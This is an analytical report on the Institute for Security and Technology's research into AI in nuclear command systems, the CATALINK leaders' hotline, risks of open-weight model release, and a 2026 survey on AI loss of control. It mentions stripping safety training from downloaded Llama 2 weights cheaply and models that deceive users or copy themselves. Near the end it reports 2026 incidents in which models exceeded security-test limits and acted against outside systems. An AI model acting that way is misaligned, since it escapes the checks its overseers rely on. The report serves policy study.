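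IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) draws three lessons from the workshop: stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions; officials and engineers need war games designed for AI in NC3; and no existing framework can credibly certify or verify AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. The third is the most useful because it identifies a specific gap that engineers and governments could work on. IST could have reached the other two without an exercise, and its summary does not connect them to anything the groups did in the four worlds.

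The foundation Longview Philanthropy supported this work and is funding a second phase, which is now part of the Perry-Shultz Center's portfolio. The second phase has four working groups, which cover competition between states, views from other countries, technical development, and norms and governance. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) reported in June that the project had held half its planned meetings, including a May session with 83 participants, and would deliver final recommendations by late 2026. The Pentagon and Strategic Command have representatives on the executive committee, which reviews the research priorities. IST can therefore take its recommendations directly to people who could adopt them, but its main audience can also help decide what it studies.

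IST's website also lists a 2026 cohort for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, apparently a training program.

### The CATALINK hotline

CATALINK is IST's most concrete proposal. Eric Grosse, a former vice president of security engineering at Google, suggested the approach at the 2019 Stanford meetings, and the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) described it.

IST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the design. A leader would type a text message on a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would find the quickest secure route to the recipient. If ordinary networks failed, the message could travel over an always-on mesh network, in which each point can pass messages to several others to route them around damage. The recipient would confirm the sender's identity with an encryption key and could then reply. IST expects delivery to take minutes.

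Leaders would exchange keys in person beforehand, so someone with a convincing deepfake but no key could not impersonate them. Each country would build its own equipment from open-source designs, using suppliers it trusts, so Russia and China would not have to rely on American hardware. Their engineers could also inspect all the code.

Existing hotlines connect only two countries at a time. IST counts eight between nuclear-armed states, from the American-Russian line of 1963 to the American-Indian line of 2015. None of the eight includes Israel or North Korea. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, so most pairs have no official hotline, although some, such as the United States and Britain, have other direct channels. CATALINK would let a leader write to several other leaders at once, and would supplement the existing lines.

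Technology may not be the main obstacle, however. At a workshop IST held in Geneva in February 2026, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, spoke about the gap between how crisis channels should work and how they perform under pressure (*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, 2026). Even a very resilient system fails if one side hesitates to answer. CATALINK's key exchange would also require hostile leaders to cooperate before the crisis in which they needed the system.

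The Geneva exercise supports the case for an authenticated backup. Four fictional nuclear-armed states lost internet and military communications after damage to undersea cables. Players could not tell deliberate deception from technical failure. They considered communicating through social media and public addresses instead, but these raised new doubts about credibility. However, IST wrote the scenario around the failure that CATALINK would address, so the exercise cannot show how likely that failure is.

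IST has published prototype code for CATALINK, and its FAQ says a prototype Puck and network are in development. Its accounts of the project's progress have varied. An earlier *Foreign Policy* article by IST and the European Leadership Network said CATALINK had "gone beyond the conceptual stage" and was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. IST's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (July 2026) still called it a blueprint. IST's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) names only Switzerland and Germany as state backers, and neither has nuclear weapons of its own. IST thinks the system would be worthwhile even if only a few nuclear-armed states joined, which is reasonable, but it has not yet announced that any have.

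### Horowitz's account of the danger

The political scientist Michael Horowitz puts more weight on a state's situation than on its software. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), he, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that governments are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. A state with submarines safely at sea can wait out a doubtful warning because it can still respond later, but one with a few vulnerable missiles may feel that it has to launch at once, and may automate part of the process to make sure it can.

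Much of IST's evidence fits this argument. Wehsener and colleagues think Russia is most likely to use AI to guarantee that its forces survive an attack. Russia's Perimetr system, which is reportedly still active, is meant to ensure retaliation and may be capable of full automation, although people have generally stayed in control of it. The researchers also expect China's long-standing fear of an undetected attack to push it toward using AI for early warning.

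If Horowitz is right, testing standards will do little to stop a frightened government from deploying poorly tested software. Making its forces less vulnerable would help more. AI could also directly weaken a state's confidence in its forces by helping a rival find its hidden missiles. IST's recommendations are better suited to mistakes that even a secure state can make, such as believing a corrupted warning. On balance, Horowitz better explains which governments will take the greatest risks, and they are probably the least likely to follow IST's advice.

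### What governments have agreed

Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is narrower than Strategic Command's policy because it does not cover the warnings and analysis that inform the decision. Neither commitment includes a way to verify it.

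The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty failed to agree on an outcome document, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), but there was some support for IST's general aims. Fifty countries backed a Swiss statement that credited crisis channels and other risk-reduction measures with helping to prevent nuclear conflict. The final draft also kept a reference to strategic risk reduction while losing stronger language on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. IST concluded in its commentary that the conference showed "consensus is still possible," even though the conference did not reach consensus. The statements the commentary quotes favor crisis communication in general and do not mention CATALINK.

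IST's influence on the commitments to human control is hard to show. The 2022 pledge came before IST's State Department report, which cites an American general's earlier assurance that the United States would not build an AI "dead hand," a system that retaliates automatically. The Biden-Xi agreement resembles one of the report's options, a bilateral commitment, but many people were proposing human control by then. IST has access to officials, since the State Department paid for its research and Strategic Command takes part in its current project. IST says in its 2025 annual report that its voice "carried weight" in meetings on nuclear crisis communications, but it does not identify a government decision that changed as a result.

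## What has IST found about open AI models and loss of control?

IST's main finding about open AI models is that most of the risks it studied grow as developers give outsiders more access to their models. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. Both results are expert judgments, and IST recruited the survey respondents through professional networks.

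### Seven levels of access

People often call an AI model open or closed, but a developer can release some parts of a model and keep others. Zoë Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, divided access into seven levels:

- Level 0, fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model or see its parts.
- Level 1, paper publication: the developer describes the model in a technical paper.
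- Level 2, query API: outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers and get answers back. An API is a connection that lets one program use another.
- Level 3, modular API: the model stays on those servers, but users can also examine some of its components.
- Level 4, gated download: people who register or apply can download the model.
- Level 5, non-gated download: anyone can download it, though the developer may hold back some components.
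- Level 6, fully open: anyone can download every component.

Brammer rated six risks at each level. The first is a "race to the bottom," in which developers cut corners on safety to release sooner. The second is malicious use, which includes fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. The third is "capability overhang," meaning abilities the developer did not foresee, and the fourth is compliance failure, in which people ignore rules and safeguards. The fifth, taking the human out of the loop, is the closest to loss of control. It covers models that act without human checks, deceive users or copy themselves. The sixth is reinforcing social bias.

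| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
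| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Five of the six risks are highest when a model is fully open. Bias is the exception, because a popular closed chatbot can spread a hidden bias to millions of users, while openness helps outsiders find it.

The ratings come from existing research, interviews, a survey of AI labs and other organizations, and closed-door meetings of a working group, not from a formula. The group revised the table over many rounds of debate. The human-out-of-the-loop row is the group's best estimate, because Brammer knew of no study that had recorded such an outcome. The race-to-the-bottom row is based on the assumption that one winner takes most of the market.

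Brammer also treated unknowns as a reason to rate a risk higher, and left benefits out of the table. The table therefore can't show whether a particular release would do more harm than good. It also gives a weak model and a very powerful one the same rating if their developers release them in the same way.

### From a paid service to a download

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot through a query API, and a customer asks it to write messages for a bank fraud. The model's safety training may make it refuse. If the customer finds a wording that gets around the training, a separate filter can still block the answer. The company can also log the exchange, limit the number of requests and close the account. When it discovers a new trick, it can fix the model for every user at once.

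Now suppose the company lets registered users download the weights. Each copy runs on the user's own computer, so the company loses its filter, logs, request limits and power to cut the user off. It can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. It still has a list of names and a license agreement, but these help only if it learns about the fraud. Users can also pass copies on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests. If the company drops registration, it loses the list of names as well.

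A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but users can remove it. Brammer cites a 2023 experiment in which Pranav Gade and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. This is the strongest evidence in the report. Brammer uses it to support the "high" rating for fully open models, but Llama 2 came with license restrictions, so it was not fully open by the report's definition, and the experiment needed only the weights. The risk of malicious use therefore probably jumps at a different point from the one in the table, as soon as users can download the weights. Holding back other components probably makes much less difference.

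Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. That barrier is weakening because developers release small, capable models and can transfer much of a large model's knowledge into a smaller one.

### The case for openness

Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about an open model, reproduce results and look for flaws. Smaller companies can build on the model without depending on a rival, which makes it harder for a few firms to control the market. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from the same month as Brammer's report, adds that the critical question is marginal risk, the extra harm that an open model makes possible compared with closed models or older technology. The evidence for marginal risk was still limited.

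Brammer replies that the benefits take time and effort from many people, while a single person can misuse a model. Developers could also support research and competition through structured access, releasing a model to outsiders in stages. This is only a partial answer, because structured access lets the developer decide who examines its model and so is a poor substitute for independent scrutiny. The Llama 2 experiment shows how cheaply users can remove safeguards, but it doesn't settle the question of marginal risk because it doesn't measure how much the unguarded model would help a criminal.

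In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. That delay gives defenders time to prepare for what downloadable models will soon be able to do. Because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, an American rule on releases would not cover them. Brammer anticipated this problem in 2023, using the example of Falcon 40B, a model from Abu Dhabi.

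Developers' safety practices also vary widely, and there is no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The paper proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. These tiers would deal with marginal risk better than IST's table does, because each model would be judged on its own abilities.

### Reducing malicious use

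IST's follow-up, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Louie Kangeter, 2024), covers ways to reduce malicious use at every stage of a model's life. It distinguishes "upstream" measures, which developers take while building a model, from "downstream" ones, which apply once others are using it. Kangeter argues that upstream measures matter more for open models because limits on their use are hard to enforce. The last column below applies that argument to each stage.

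| Stage | Example of a measure | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Remove suspicious data and disclose sources | Still works |
| Model architecture | Security standards to prevent theft of the model | Little use, since anyone can download it |
| Training and evaluation | Red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse the model | Works before release, but later fixes won't reach every copy |
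| Deployment | Monitor the model for misuse | The developer can't see most use |
| Application | Restrict what apps may do with the model | Hard to enforce |
| User interaction | Prosecute people who commit crimes with AI | Still works if police can identify them |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Public channels for reporting misuse | Reports still help, but the developer can't cut off access |

Some of Kangeter's evidence concerns closed models. OpenAI found that groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write social media comments and invent fake accounts, though they struggled to attract real engagement. OpenAI could notice this misuse because the models ran on its own servers, so the case illustrates the value of control but doesn't show that openness caused harm.

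The framework is most useful as a checklist. Kangeter does not rank the measures by cost or effect, and legal protection for whistleblowers appears at three stages.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Tiffany Saade then studied compliance failures in a two-part series. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* (2024) examined 11 cases from other industries, including nuclear power and financial services, and classified the failures as institutional, procedural or performance-related. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (2025) recommended remedies such as making AI systems easier to explain, disclosing evaluation results and reducing bias throughout development. Past failures are a sensible source of ideas, but the cases can't show which practices made the difference without a comparison to similar organizations that avoided failure.

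### Who answered the 2026 survey

In October 2025 IST and the Future of Life Institute launched the AI Risk Barometer, a project to find out how national security professionals view advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Tkeshelashvili and Ritika Verma work at IST, and their co-authors, Bridget Williams and Rebecca Ceppas de Castro, work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

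IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. All were based in the United States, and 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. IST used a convenience sample, recruiting people it could reach through professional networks and participants' suggestions. It offered each respondent $150.

In the foreword, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, write that IST chose the sample size to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction." A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't prevent bias that comes from who was invited or who accepted. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all practitioners are worried about AI and that worried people are twice as likely to respond. About two-thirds of respondents would be worried, whether IST invited 350 people or 35,000.

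Most respondents (85%) worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Its results are therefore better evidence about AI specialists in Washington than about the national security community as a whole.

The Future of Life Institute's support raises a separate concern, because the institute campaigns on the same subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says it developed the questions itself with outside advisers and followed its independence policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's involvement is a further safeguard, though it doesn't change who was in the sample.

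### Loss of control and catastrophe

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%. In the press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST wrote that 33% of respondents "expected" loss of control. That is a different claim, since someone who gives an event a 33% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

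Respondents considered mass death much less likely. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must either think that AI could escape human control without killing millions or have taken "outside human control" to include fairly limited failures.

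IST's headline result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk above their limit, nine in the same range and 22 below. The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. According to a chart heading in the report, "most experts" put the risk above their limit, but only 45% of the 56 did.

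Respondents' median best guess for when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. For AI that significantly surpasses humans, it was 2038, although 20 respondents thought this would never happen. For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Nineteen people put these years in an impossible order, two of them by reversing the list, so small differences in the survey's probability estimates don't mean much.

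### Threats, war and policy

The most common fear was misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. It was among the top three threats for 72% of respondents, while 51% chose automated disinformation and 39% chose the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI. Asked where defenses were weakest, respondents most often chose the speed of response (59%). Many also wrote that the government lacked the expertise to check what AI companies told it.

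Respondents' main worry about military use of AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. Some 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) autonomously. A ban on AI in mass surveillance had the least support of the proposed limits, at 52%. Some 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

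Most respondents (61%) also supported arms control agreements on AI weapons, while 10% opposed them. Yet they rated international coordination as the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, well behind testing and technical safeguards.

Reiner and Shanahan describe the group's preferred balance between speed and safety as "tilted toward caution," but only slightly more answers leaned toward safety (32%) than toward speed (29%), a difference of about three people. Another 38% chose "balanced."

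More than a third of respondents rated the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning," but no one gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk. A gap this sharp looks suspicious and might reflect a problem with the questionnaire or the data.

### The three specialist modules

Respondents could also answer questions in fields they knew well. These groups were small and self-selected.

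Half of the nuclear module's 42 respondents were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into NC3, nine were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. When asked for their top three risks, 62% included wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. In written answers, respondents feared accidental nuclear use more than a deliberate attack. They had some trust in AI for protective tasks but very little for command authority.

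Another 42 people answered the cybersecurity module. Most (81%) expected AI to improve every type of cyber defense listed, but 57% thought it would favor attackers in the near term. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48% said this would depend entirely on how the system was built. Some kind of standard was favored by 93%, but only 26% chose the one option described as mandatory, a set of federal rules for all sectors. IST said in its press release that 93% favored mandatory regulation.

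In the chemical and biological module, which had only 25 respondents, 52% thought AI helped attackers more than defenders, and 12% thought the opposite. They worried more about biology than chemistry. Seven in ten thought AI was already raising the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. They disagreed about how much AI's ability to design pathogens would help an attacker, who would still have to grow, store and spread them.

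### Warning signs and self-improving AI

The survey closed shortly before OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed, in July and August 2026, that models had gone beyond the limits of security tests and acted against outside systems. Tkeshelashvili said the incidents would surely have influenced the answers.

IST has published a framework of "indications and warnings" for loss of control. The method comes from intelligence work, in which analysts list the signs they would expect to see before an attack and then watch for them. It works only if the signs appear early enough and someone has the authority to act on them. Survey respondents split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and several wrote that the government had no process for turning a warning into a decision. Investigators could test the framework on the summer's incidents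 by checking whether its signs were visible beforehand.

In August 2026 IST received an $875,000 grant for its project on recursive self-improvement. Each round of self-improvement might leave people less time to notice a problem and respond. The project is too new to judge by its results, but there is demand for the work. That summer more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

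There is little evidence that IST's AI research has changed decisions at labs or in government. People from leading labs joined the working group on access, but that doesn't show that any lab changed how it releases models. In March 2025 IST sent the US standards agency NIST a letter commenting on its draft guidelines for preventing misuse of powerful models. The letter, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drew on Kangeter's report and proposed additions on insider threats and on measuring whether safeguards work, but it doesn't show that NIST adopted the proposals. The survey received favorable coverage from Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from nuclear launch decisions. Almost all the survey's respondents held the same view, but IST did not publish the survey until September.
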